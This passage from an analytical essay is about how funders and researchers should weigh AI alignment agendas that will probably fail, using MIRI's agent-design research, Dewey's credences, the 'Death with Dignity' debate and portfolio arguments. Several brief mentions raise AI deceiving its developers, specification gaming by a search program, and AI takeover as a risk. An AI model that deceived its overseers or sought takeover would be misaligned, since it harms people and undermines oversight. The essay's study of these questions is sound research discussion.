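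The agents may have converged because the early results were promising or because they all think alike. Nobody can tell which without a comparison population. Some agents moved on to unrelated topics when a later call for proposals named no direction, so the convergence was not permanent.

### Whether cheap AI labour helps unlikely agendas

Cheap AI agents would remove one of the main obstacles to staffing an agenda that will probably fail, because they have no careers to risk. A funder could assign fifty of them to an agenda with a 10% chance of success and pay only for the computing.

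However, fifty agents will not make fifty separate attempts if most of their ideas are duplicates, as they were in the study that Asaria and colleagues cite. In the earlier example, 32 people working on the long shot gave it an 8.0% chance of success. If only one agent in twenty added anything new, 320 agents would be equivalent to 16 people and would give it a 5.5% chance. The true ratio could be very different for agents with different roles and instructions, but the number of agents is still a poor measure of how much work an agenda is getting.

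Organisation may reduce the problem. Asaria and colleagues report an experiment with 16 agents in which a network with lead agents, review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents with the same budget. This result, the duplicate ideas and the behaviour of their own population were all observed, but the evidence that shared AI advice leaves a community with worse approaches in the long run comes from simulation.

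Cheap labour also produces a lot of work that somebody has to check. One of Asaria and colleagues' smaller calls for proposals attracted nearly a hundred. In *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 language-model agents in a simulated scientific community published 274 papers without one successful replication. The simulation's rules decided whether a replication succeeded, so the result illustrates a possible bottleneck but doesn't show that real AI research would have it.

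On this evidence, cheap AI labour probably won't help agendas that are unlikely to succeed unless somebody directs it to them. If agents built on similar models choose their own work, they may well choose the same work, and researchers could mistake a large number of agents for a thorough search.

### From simulations to a real field

A funder cannot use any of these models to work out how many people to put on an agenda. Weisberg and Muldoon warned that it was too early to draw quantitative conclusions from their model, and correcting their code later changed the followers' success rate from 0% to 79%. To get a number from such a model, a funder would need to know the shape of the map, how easily researchers can change direction and how often their results are misleading, and alignment researchers do not know any of these.

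The models also leave out the researcher who thinks she will probably fail. Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks go to untried points because they are untried, without estimating what they will find there. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that their agents see the value of each approach directly and so have no beliefs that could be mistaken. Simulated mavericks therefore cannot show whether a researcher who gives her approach a 10% chance of success would work as hard as one who expects to succeed, or whether she would know when to stop.

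The models can show that something is possible and how it might happen, which gives a funder useful questions to ask. Before paying three people to work on a neglected agenda, she could ask whether anyone else could build on a success, and whether the three rely on the same AI tools as everyone they are supposed to differ from. The answers might change her mind about the grant, but she would need another reason to fund three people rather than two or ten.

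## A funder's 10% credence in MIRI's agent-design research

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had to decide how much to spend on a research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI smarter than people. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, published his estimate that the programme had about a 10% chance of being a significant help. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of it.

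### A theory of ideal reasoning

The programme is called "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to describe from first principles how such a system should reason and decide, before anyone built one smarter than people. They compare the task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know the ideal can explain why their shortcuts work. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar ideal for intelligence in general.

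MIRI divides its agent-design research into four problems. The first is to describe how a system can learn about a world that it is part of, since most formal theories place the learner outside. The second is decision theory, the study of what makes an action the best one available. Suppose a program must either cooperate with an exact copy of itself or betray it, and each copy gains by betrayal whatever the other does. By standard causal reasoning, the program should betray its copy, although the two are bound to choose alike and would both do better by cooperating. The third problem is logical uncertainty. A program can know exactly how a complicated machine works without having worked out what it will do, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The fourth problem, "Vingean reflection", is how a system can trust a smarter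 successor whose choices it cannot predict.

MIRI thought this theory was necessary because testing would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A system much more capable than its designers could find far stranger solutions, and by then the designers might be unable to intervene. MIRI's researchers expected that designers who did not understand how such a system ought to reason would make many mistakes, some of them catastrophic.

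Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four claims of very different strength that people have made in defense of HRAD. The weakest is that the research will produce some useful knowledge. A stronger claim is that people have no hope of aligning advanced AI unless they become less confused about what agents are. The two strongest claims call for a precise theory, either one that lets people build at least one safe system or one that predicts how any system will behave, including those built by people who ignored the theory. A credence that "HRAD will help" could refer to any of these claims.

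### Dewey's two estimates

Open Philanthropy had already tried to judge the research by its results. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student, to review some of MIRI's best recent work. With one notable exception, they found it competent but unimpressive. The advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence that it had made little progress.

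Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The following year, he estimated about a 25% chance that HRAD's theories would apply to early advanced AI systems. He had found no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. Few AI researchers had taken up HRAD, although several worked on other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction. Dewey concluded that a mature version of HRAD had about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems if they did relatively little other alignment work.

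But researchers were doing other alignment work. Dewey was especially hopeful about training AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways people approve of, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. He was about 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than HRAD. If that research succeeded, HRAD would have little left to contribute. This led him to lower his credence to about 10%.

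As Dewey said, the 10% is the figure that matters for the decision, because the 20% describes a world in which hardly anyone tries anything else. Money spent on HRAD makes a difference only if HRAD helps where other methods would have fallen short. The 10% already accounts for this, so a funder who starts from it should not also reduce W, the value of success, in the earlier formula.

Dewey did not publish a calculation for the step from 20% to 10%. Halving the figure implies that, if HRAD could help, there was about an even chance that other research would make it unnecessary. If he had treated his 75% as the chance that other research would be enough, and as independent of HRAD's prospects, he would have gotten 5%. A higher figure makes sense if HRAD is most likely to be useful when learning from people fails, and Dewey said that serious problems with learning from people would make him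 more optimistic about HRAD.

The 10% is conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so it is not the chance that a grant will succeed. Suppose a grant would raise the chance of reaching maturity from 20% to 25%. With a credence of 10%, the grant adds half a percentage point to the chance that HRAD makes the difference. A funder who mistakenly used a credence of 20% would think it added a whole point.

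### Why he wanted some research but no expansion

Dewey supported HRAD despite these odds mainly because AI researchers and other funders were likely to neglect it. If it turned out to be important, Open Philanthropy's money might have made a large difference. MIRI could also expand with money alone, while other technical safety projects had also needed a lot of staff time.

He also wanted the field to be able to discover if he was wrong. He thought funders should support enough HRAD research to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to let other researchers encounter it and perhaps become advocates. That year, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna made the related argument that MIRI was useful because it explored assumptions other groups did not share.

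Finding out whether an idea has promise takes fewer people than developing it fully, and Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size, so he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's safety grants at that stage to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its risks. HRAD was a poor way to do that because it interested few machine learning researchers. One reader replied that even with a credence of 10% he would want as many people on HRAD as were available, but that credence alone does not determine how valuable another researcher would be.

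Dewey partly acknowledged a weakness in the argument from learning. He said that trying to apply HRAD-style theories to current AI systems would be very informative, and that success there was the most likely way for him to become more optimistic. But much of his remaining credence came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from current systems, and he did not know how to get much evidence about that case. The research he wanted to fund could therefore provide the least evidence about the circumstances in which he thought HRAD was most likely to matter.

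Open Philanthropy had attached something like a stopping rule to its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, in 2016. It planned a more thorough reassessment after two years and expected to need a stronger case to renew the grant. That case could rest on a clearer argument for HRAD's relevance, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda or some other new benefit. These criteria left a lot of room for judgement.

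### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought Dewey had summarised the case for HRAD decently, but he changed the premise about small mistakes. He worried about early design decisions that look small but make the finished system extremely hard to align, and did not think every minor flaw in an advanced system would cause a catastrophe. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes more than forty years later.

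Soares also said that if a careful team failed, he would expect it to get stuck. It would probably either be unable to build the system, or see that the system was misaligned and not know how to fix it. He hoped basic theory would help with many such problems at once, so he did not justify each topic by a particular disaster it would prevent.

Soares answered Dewey's point about HRAD's lack of practical successes by saying that Dewey was looking at the wrong examples. AIXI, the best-known complete theory of an ideal agent, had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, whose theories engineers and AI researchers use constantly.

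This is a fair reply to the demand for a complete theory, since probability theory is useful even without a full account of intelligence. It better supports the claim that HRAD would make people less confused than the claim that building an aligned system requires a precise theory. It also relies on famous successes, but to estimate HRAD's chances from history, one would also need to know how many equally ambitious theories led nowhere.

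### When somebody you respect disagrees

Dewey gave considerable weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers. He considered them thoughtful and dedicated, and MIRI had been among the first to argue in detail that AI could be catastrophic. Their optimism raised the minimum credence he would give HRAD, because he thought it would be a mistake to put only a 1% chance on their views being closer to the truth than his.

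Suppose a funder would give an agenda a 5% chance of success on the arguments alone, while its researchers give it 60%. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the researchers' assessment is the better one, her overall estimate should be about 5.6%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance, it should be 10.5%. More than half of that 10.5% comes from her trust in the researchers, so she should ask how strong their opinion is as evidence.

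A funder should raise her credence in response to a more optimistic peer if the peer knows something she does not, and would probably have been less optimistic if the agenda were bad. MIRI's researchers had thought about the problem for years, but people who consider HRAD hopeless seldom join MIRI, and almost any agenda with a dedicated team will have well-informed optimists. Christiano's opinion was better evidence in this respect because he was developing a rival approach. He tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's work, and he had also thought about such questions the longest. He may not have been completely independent, since Open Philanthropy noted that he might have collaborated on some of MIRI's older papers.

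Sceptics can also fail this test. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers all either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. People with similar training may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent advisers.

Dewey's view of MIRI's decision theory work is a good example of how to weigh such opinions. He was fairly sure the work was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up. He relied mainly on conversations with the very few he knew had evaluated it seriously, and he attributed the others' lack of interest to poor communication and social barriers. He could not explain away the doubts about HRAD so easily, because the reviewers had mostly understood the papers and still saw little in them that would reduce the risks from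 AI.

If a funder can explain a peer's optimism by who chose to join the project, or finds that it rests on an intuition she cannot check, she should leave her credence roughly where it is. She may still have good reasons to fund the researchers. Believers may persist where a half-hearted team would give up, so the same grant may bring the agenda closer to maturity, and if they fail, their failure is better evidence against it. The researchers may also have no better use for their time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that supporting MIRI would generally not draw researchers away from places where they would do more good. In the earlier formula, these considerations raise Δp or lower A without changing the probability that a mature theory would help.

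### The grants and the research after 2017

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was not far below the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016 because of its doubts about the research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's note on the grant, gives two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it was less worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

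Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, although its advisers were still sceptical on balance. The review reduced its uncertainty about the quality of MIRI's mathematics, but it is less clear that this should have changed Dewey's 10%, which depended largely on whether such mathematics would apply to real AI systems. Open Philanthropy also relied on other funders' judgement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the larger grant was conditional on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

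Open Philanthropy gave a further $2.65 million in 2019. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* note for that year says that the pros and cons looked much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A $7.7 million grant in 2020 brought total general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million. The 2016 condition had not been much of a stopping rule, since the grants grew even though Open Philanthropy's view of the research had changed little by 2019.

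By then MIRI was spending much of its effort on new research directions it had begun in 2017, which Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called "quite contiguous" with the older agenda. MIRI's researchers now wrote software to test their ideas and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. Soares reported that none of the people involved expected the work to die soon. MIRI also decided to keep its research unpublished by default, which made it harder for outside researchers to come across the new work and become advocates for it, as Dewey had hoped they would for HRAD.

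Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope to keep it as their main focus, partly because they believed AI might arrive before the research could pay off. He was referring to the research directions begun in 2017. Other MIRI researchers went on publishing theoretical work in the older style, and some still hoped to rescue the new projects.

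MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alternatives, so they did not turn to the methods Dewey preferred. Yudkowsky's public statements became more pessimistic in 2022. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and the whole field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It still supported some of this research, but its main aim was now to persuade governments and the public that frontier AI development must stop. According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022. The new strategy has attracted money, and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI's reserves have roughly tripled.

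### Judging the decision by its result

If HRAD did not prove a significant help, that would not show that the sceptics were right or that Open Philanthropy wasted its money. Such a failure had a 90% chance of happening if Dewey's 10% was accurate, and a 99% chance if the true figure was 1%, so it is almost as likely under either figure. Failure is better evidence against great optimism. Someone who thought 10% and 60% equally plausible before a failure should afterwards give the 60% figure only about a 31% chance of having been right.

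Dewey estimated the chance that a mature HRAD theory would help, and MIRI never produced one, so his estimate remains untested. MIRI's slow progress is a reason to have expected less from each grant, but it does not show what a finished theory could have done.

AI's development since then is stronger evidence about HRAD. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Today's most capable systems are large neural networks, which makes HRAD look less applicable than it did in 2017. But nobody yet knows whether methods based on learning from people will keep much more capable systems aligned, and Dewey's step from 20% to 10% depended on the prospects of those methods.

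The grants were for general support, so they paid for more than HRAD. MIRI says that the major donations it received in 2020 and 2021 helped it go for years without another fundraiser, and during that time it moved into policy and public communication. Someone who values that newer work may think the money was well spent even though the research disappointed. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that MIRI might again do good in ways that were hard to predict, but this was a reason to fund the organisation and had little to do with how likely its theory was to succeed.

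As a test of whether Dewey was wrong, the results were disappointing. In 2020 Soares could not say whether the 2017 project had failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Outsiders were in a worse position to judge because MIRI had kept most of that work private. A funder who backs an unlikely agenda mainly to find out whether she has underrated it should agree with the researchers beforehand on what they will publish and which results would change her mind.

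## The 2022 dispute over how to work when failure is likely

Daniel Dewey gave one research programme a 10% chance of helping. On 1 April 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a far gloomier view of alignment research as a whole. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem, and that its chance of surviving advanced AI was so small that doubling it would only move it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people who found this paralysing aim instead to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

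The post is usually called "Death with Dignity". Some readers wondered whether Yudkowsky meant it, because it was dated April 1 and its title announced a new MIRI strategy. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, replied that he had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points on other days. Ladish assumed for the sake of argument that humanity would probably fail, and asked which frame of mind would then help people do the most useful work.

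### Counting progress in log-odds

On Yudkowsky's proposal, work can count as progress even if humanity remains almost certain to die. If researchers find a way to warn a company that its AI may be planning to deceive it, for example, humanity is better placed than if nobody had tried, even though the company may ignore them. He measured such progress by the log-odds of survival, which are the logarithm of the odds:

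**log-odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))**

Here p is the chance of survival. The unit is the bit, and every doubling of the odds adds one bit, wherever it starts:

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 33% | 50% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore counts about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, although the second increase is about 170 times as large in percentage points. Plotted against log-odds, the chance of survival follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

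In 2017, Yudkowsky had used this curve to give almost the opposite advice. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert hears about a company building drones to buy and sell goods, whose head does not take security seriously. The expert puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks very tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. The expert concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they cannot save. A project with a 15% chance of success, by contrast, would be worth pushing to 30%.

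Rescuing the drone company would be the greater achievement in log-odds, at 2.3 bits compared with 1.3, but it would add only 0.0004 percentage points of probability, compared with 15. The two pieces of advice are not strictly inconsistent, because the expert can leave and help another company, while humanity has no other planet with better prospects. But an individual researcher often can leave, perhaps to work on a different danger. To compare that work with alignment, she needs the change in probability, Δp in the earlier formula.

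### Whether the measure suits someone who wants to survive

When two projects start from the same chance of survival and their effects are known for sure, log-odds and probability give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when the effects are uncertain. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a bold plan is equally likely to raise it to 3% or lower it to 0.2%. On average the plan raises it to 1.6%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should favour the plan. But the average of the two log-odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.8%, so someone who maximised expected log-odds would reject the plan.

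The same arithmetic can make learning more look harmful. If a test will reveal whether the chance of survival is 1.9% or 0.1%, each equally likely, running it lowers the expected log-odds of survival by 1.2 bits, even though the test doesn't change the danger and might help people plan.

Yudkowsky answered an objection of this kind by saying that in the long run one should maximize probability itself. He meant log-odds to guide individual steps when many more will follow. In his comparison, a gambler who expects to keep betting should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because losing would leave her nothing for later bets.

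This is a good defence if many gains will follow. Ten successive doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%. The first would add only a tenth of a percentage point and the last nearly 17, but the final figure depends equally on all ten, so they deserve equal credit. But Yudkowsky predicted only a handful of projects worth a few bits, followed by more bad news and then death. Three doublings would raise the chance from 0.1% to only 0.8%. And anyone who confidently expected all ten should already put the chance of survival near 51%.

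The measure is more useful for discussing research than for choosing a career. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of survival at 1% and another at 80%, and they agree that some result doubles the odds. The first now says 2% and the second 89%. They would disagree about how many percentage points the result was worth, but they can agree that it was worth one bit.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish took his alternative from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, after Eli Rose raised the comparison in a conversation about Yudkowsky's post. Players who are slightly behind can limit their losses and wait. This almost always fails when they are far behind, so good players look for their "outs", the lucky draws of their own or unlucky draws by their opponent that would still let them win. They then plan for one of those cases, however unlikely.

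Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck. If she attacks now, she will be defenceless, but drawing either of two particular cards next turn will win her the game. If she holds back, she will survive a little longer but cannot win. She should attack, which gives her a 5% chance of winning. She plays as though a winning card were on top of the deck, while believing that it almost certainly isn't. This is conditional planning, in which a person chooses actions to suit a circumstance without becoming more confident that it holds.

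Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy and differed only in mindset. He did not want people to pick a clever scheme and assume it would work. Since nobody knows what all the outs are, he thought that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, by searching for new alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that would buy time.

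He did think a researcher could legitimately work on one part of a plan by assuming the other parts would succeed, even while doubting that they would. Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right. For example, survival might require a good alignment method, enough time to develop it and companies willing to use it, with chances of 20%, 30% and 50%. If these are independent, the plan has a 3% chance. A researcher who raises the first figure from 20% to 21% adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of survival. She can assume enough time and willing companies when she designs her method, because it would be useless without them. But if she leaves out their probabilities when she compares this job with another, she will count her contribution as a full percentage point.

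### Betting on the less likely world

Whether to plan for an unlikely situation depends on how much one could achieve in it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard, meaning that powerful AI will pursue destructive goals unless someone makes a deep theoretical advance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is easy, meaning that careful use of familiar methods could be enough. She can choose from four projects, and the table shows how many percentage points each would add to the chance of survival.

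| Project | If alignment is hard (80%) | If alignment is easy (20%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for the hard case | 0.01 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Better versions of familiar methods | 0 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| A drastic scheme that needs alignment to be easy | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.002 |
| General work that helps in both cases | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.022 |

Of the first two options, she should choose the one suited to the easy world. Although the hard world is four times as probable, she can do ten times as much good in the easy one. As with any agenda, crowding could reverse the choice. If other people's work on the familiar methods cut her gain in the easy world to 0.02 points, she should work on the theory instead.

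On the logistic curve, a given gain in log-odds raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50%. Suppose a researcher's work would add a hundredth of a bit to the log-odds of survival in any world. If the chance of survival is 1% or 99%, the work raises it by about 0.007 percentage points, but if the chance is 50%, the work raises it by 0.17 points, some 25 times as much. A pessimist who thinks humanity is probably at the bottom of the curve can therefore have good reason to prepare for the possibility that it is in the middle.

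Advocates of human intelligence amplification use this kind of reasoning. They want to develop genetic methods that would let parents have more intelligent children, who might later be better at problems such as alignment. This would take decades, and many people in the field expect AI to overtake humans sooner. *FAQ isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (August 2026) argues that the work would still do a lot of good. *New cause area* accepts that slowing AI down is the top priority, but adds that "in the long run, you still need an out", and that getting one in 40 years would be much better than in 50. People can accept this argument without believing that AI is far off, as long as the chance of a long wait is large enough, and the work neglected enough, to outweigh what the same people could do about AI that arrives soon.

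### How conditional plans go wrong

The drastic scheme in the table shows one danger of acting as though alignment were easy. A researcher who did so would choose this scheme because it has the largest gain of the four if alignment is easy, but it does harm overall because of its effects if alignment is not easy, which she has stopped considering. Yudkowsky expected schemes born of desperation to be harmful quite often, because their inventors answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Ladish agreed that most extreme or violent plans are bad. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader still worried that, because it is much easier to cause great damage than to solve alignment, a few people who applied the advice badly could outweigh many who applied it well.

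That reader mainly objected that alignment researchers, unlike *Magic* players, don't know what is in their deck, so they can be wrong about which worlds are winnable as well as how probable those worlds are. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that a scheme that seems 40% likely to work in such an unfamiliar field has practically no chance. He was exaggerating, but smaller errors are enough to change the decision. If the researcher would really add 0.03 points in the easy world instead of 0.10, her expected gain would fall from 0.020 to 0.006, and the theory would be the better choice.

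Convenient assumptions also tend to accumulate. Someone might assume that AI progress will be gradual, that today's methods will carry over to stronger systems, that companies will share their safety research, and that governments will cooperate. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 0.8%. A project that would add 0.10 points if they all held has an expected gain of 0.0008, a tenth of the theory's expected gain. Yudkowsky thought that an argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption could justify making one such assumption in a lifetime, and that people who reason this way lose count of how many they have made. That limit is too strict, since assumptions can support each other. For example, governments that cooperate may well make companies share their research. But a researcher should at least write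 down her assumptions and estimate the chance that all of them hold.

General work avoids much of this trouble. In the table, it is 80% as good in each world as the project specialised for that world, and its expected gain is higher than that of either specialised project. It would still be higher at 72%. Another reader of Ladish's post argued that when one of your outs is simply that things are less bad than you think, ordinary good play is usually better than gambling on a particular card. This seems right for skills and tools that many agendas can use. It is less convincing for theoretical research, where a project designed to suit every assumption may make little progress under any of them.

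Another worry in the discussion was that a hundred people playing to their own outs would work at cross-purposes. In the models of divided labour, it often helps to have a hundred people try different things, but the people in those models only compete for credit and cannot wreck each other's projects. The worry is therefore most serious for plans that involve governments or public opinion, where one group's campaign can spoil another's.

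### Staying with the hard problem

Pessimists who think alignment is hopeless if it is hard may conclude that they should all act as though it were easy. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher developing a plan for the hard version, did the same kind of multiplication and reached the opposite conclusion. She thought that alignment was very likely hard and that her plan was workable enough to be the better bet. In the table's terms, her gain in the hard world was well above 0.01. If it were 0.03, the theory's expected gain would be 0.024, the highest of the four.

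Leake also objected to the idea of saving the "timelines" in which alignment is easy. The result of a coin toss may differ between possible futures, so a person who bets on heads can think of herself as winning in half of them. But the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact, like whether a number is prime, and is the same in every future. If alignment is hard, a plan that assumes it is easy saves none of them. This makes no difference to someone who is maximising her credence in survival, since a 20% credence about a fixed fact enters the calculation in the same way as a 20% chance, but it should matter to someone who was comforted by the thought of saving a fifth of all futures.

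Another reason to stay is that nobody can find out how hard the problem is without attempting it. Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's failed effort, because a serious attempt might have been enough to solve the problem. Dewey had made a similar argument for funding some of MIRI's research. The argument is strongest for the first few people to try and weakens with each failure.

### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

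In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed the premise both sides had accepted. He thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem stopped growing and had no surprising new ideas.

He argued first that developers might be able to align AI of roughly human ability without a breakthrough. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Developers could also train some AIs to expose the faults of others, search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, and perhaps train on a model's internal states. He then argued that large numbers of such AIs could do alignment research, watch for dangerous systems and help persuade governments to act. If the aligned AIs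 greatly outnumbered the misaligned ones, humanity would have a fair chance of keeping that advantage.

Karnofsky admitted that all this was vague and that each step could fail. For example, AI might advance quickly from human ability to far beyond it, though he gave that less than a 50% chance. He argued that most successful human projects look messy up close, and that a mosquito net with holes still prevents some malaria. He thought humanity was on the steep part of the curve, where security, regulation and good communication all help. He also suspected that some people liked the idea that only a miracle could save humanity because it excused them from everything except brilliant research.

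A plausible story of success is enough to refute near-certainty of doom, but it doesn't show whether the chance is 10% or 60%. Later evidence hasn't settled the matter either. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers its estimate for one feared difficulty, that a model trained only to predict text would become an agent with its own aims, from 5–10% to 1–5%, but it treats this as having always been a minor part of the problem. Karnofsky was encouraged that the leading models at the time owed little to reinforcement learning, and warned that more training on outcomes would make things worse. Developers have since greatly expanded that kind of training. Participants in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* still disagree. One thinks Paul Christiano's forecasts have been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, while another believes the evidence that Anthropic's models are aligned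 is getting weaker as they become more capable.

A researcher who adopts Karnofsky's odds instead of Yudkowsky's may not need to change projects, but she has less reason to make special assumptions. At odds of 10% or more, ordinary work on the problem as she sees it can produce a noticeable gain.

### Working without expecting to succeed

Yudkowsky and Ladish both wanted people to keep working and to be honest about the odds. Yudkowsky proposed dignity as a goal people could reach. A commenter on Ladish's post defended the idea and thought people could sense which of two plans was more dignified even when both seemed to leave the chance of survival at zero. Dignity would then be a more sensitive measure than the estimated chance of survival, as long as it tracked how useful a plan was and not just how noble it looked.

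The phrase reminded Ladish of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred to keep hoping for a good future while admitting that it was improbable. He also said that a leading alignment researcher's motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, prompted by the post, calls near-certainty of death wrong and "very damaging" if the community widely adopts it.

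All of this is testimony, and nobody in the dispute measured how well people work under either description. Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was bad for him personally, but not very confident that his own would suit people in general. Yudkowsky's experience suggests that low odds do reduce effort. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He defended this by arguing that effort matters more where the curve is steep, an argument about probability rather than log-odds.

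The card player is an imperfect model for a researcher. Someone who plays to a 5% out loses nineteen times in twenty, but over hundreds of games she will sometimes see the gamble succeed. A researcher may have time for only three or four agendas in her career, so she probably needs smaller successes along the way, such as results other people can use.

Researchers can also come to believe what they had only hoped was true. A researcher who designs every experiment for the easy world, among colleagues who do the same, may slowly forget that she gave that world only a 20% chance. She may then add a second convenient assumption without noticing, or tell a funder that her project is likely to work. Endorsement in Fleisher's sense carries the same risk, as does Christiano's defence of his agenda as a backup in case other methods fail.

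Yudkowsky's remedy was to refuse to make the assumption, but that would also rule out worthwhile bets. A researcher can instead write down how probable the assumption must be for her bet to remain a good one. In the table's example, familiar methods are a better choice than theory as long as she gives the easy world more than about a 9% chance. If new evidence lowers her estimate from 20% to 5%, she should change projects, and she is more likely to do so if she set the threshold before spending three years hoping the project would work.

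## Attempts to widen the range of alignment approaches

Researchers can more easily justify betting on an unlikely assumption when others are betting on different ones. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Victoria Krakovna (2017) proposed that the field spread its work in this way. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so she wanted teams to start from different assumptions, in the hope that at least some would turn out to be right. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

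### Counting assumptions instead of projects

Alignment researchers make different assumptions about how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Those who expect a close resemblance tend to experiment on today's models, while those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles. They also disagree about whether to define a concept such as "harm" explicitly or let systems learn it from people, and about whether AI will be a single unified agent or a collection of separately trained parts. MIRI's agent-design research assumed a unified agent and relatively little resemblance to current systems. Krakovna valued it for this unusual combination, although she acknowledged that it was controversial.

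This standard can favour a project with poor odds. Suppose five projects each have a 20% chance of success. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. But perhaps all five can work only if future systems resemble today's. If that has a 60% chance of being true, and each project then has an independent one-in-three chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 52%. Adding more projects that share this assumption could not raise it above 60%. Approaches that share an assumption tend to fail in the same circumstances, which is called correlated failure.

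A sixth project of the same kind would add 2.6 percentage points. A project that can work only if future systems are very different, and has a one-in-four chance in that case, has a 10% chance of success overall, half that of each of the others. But it would add the full 10 points, because no other project could succeed in those circumstances.

Krakovna's word "reasonable" matters because people can invent assumptions faster than anyone can cover them. If a project has a one-in-four chance of succeeding when its assumption holds, and the five existing projects would all fail in that case, the assumption must be at least 10% likely for the project to add more than a sixth project like them would. If nine such projects already exist, a 2% likelihood is enough. A field with hundreds of people working from one set of assumptions can therefore justify covering some quite improbable ones.

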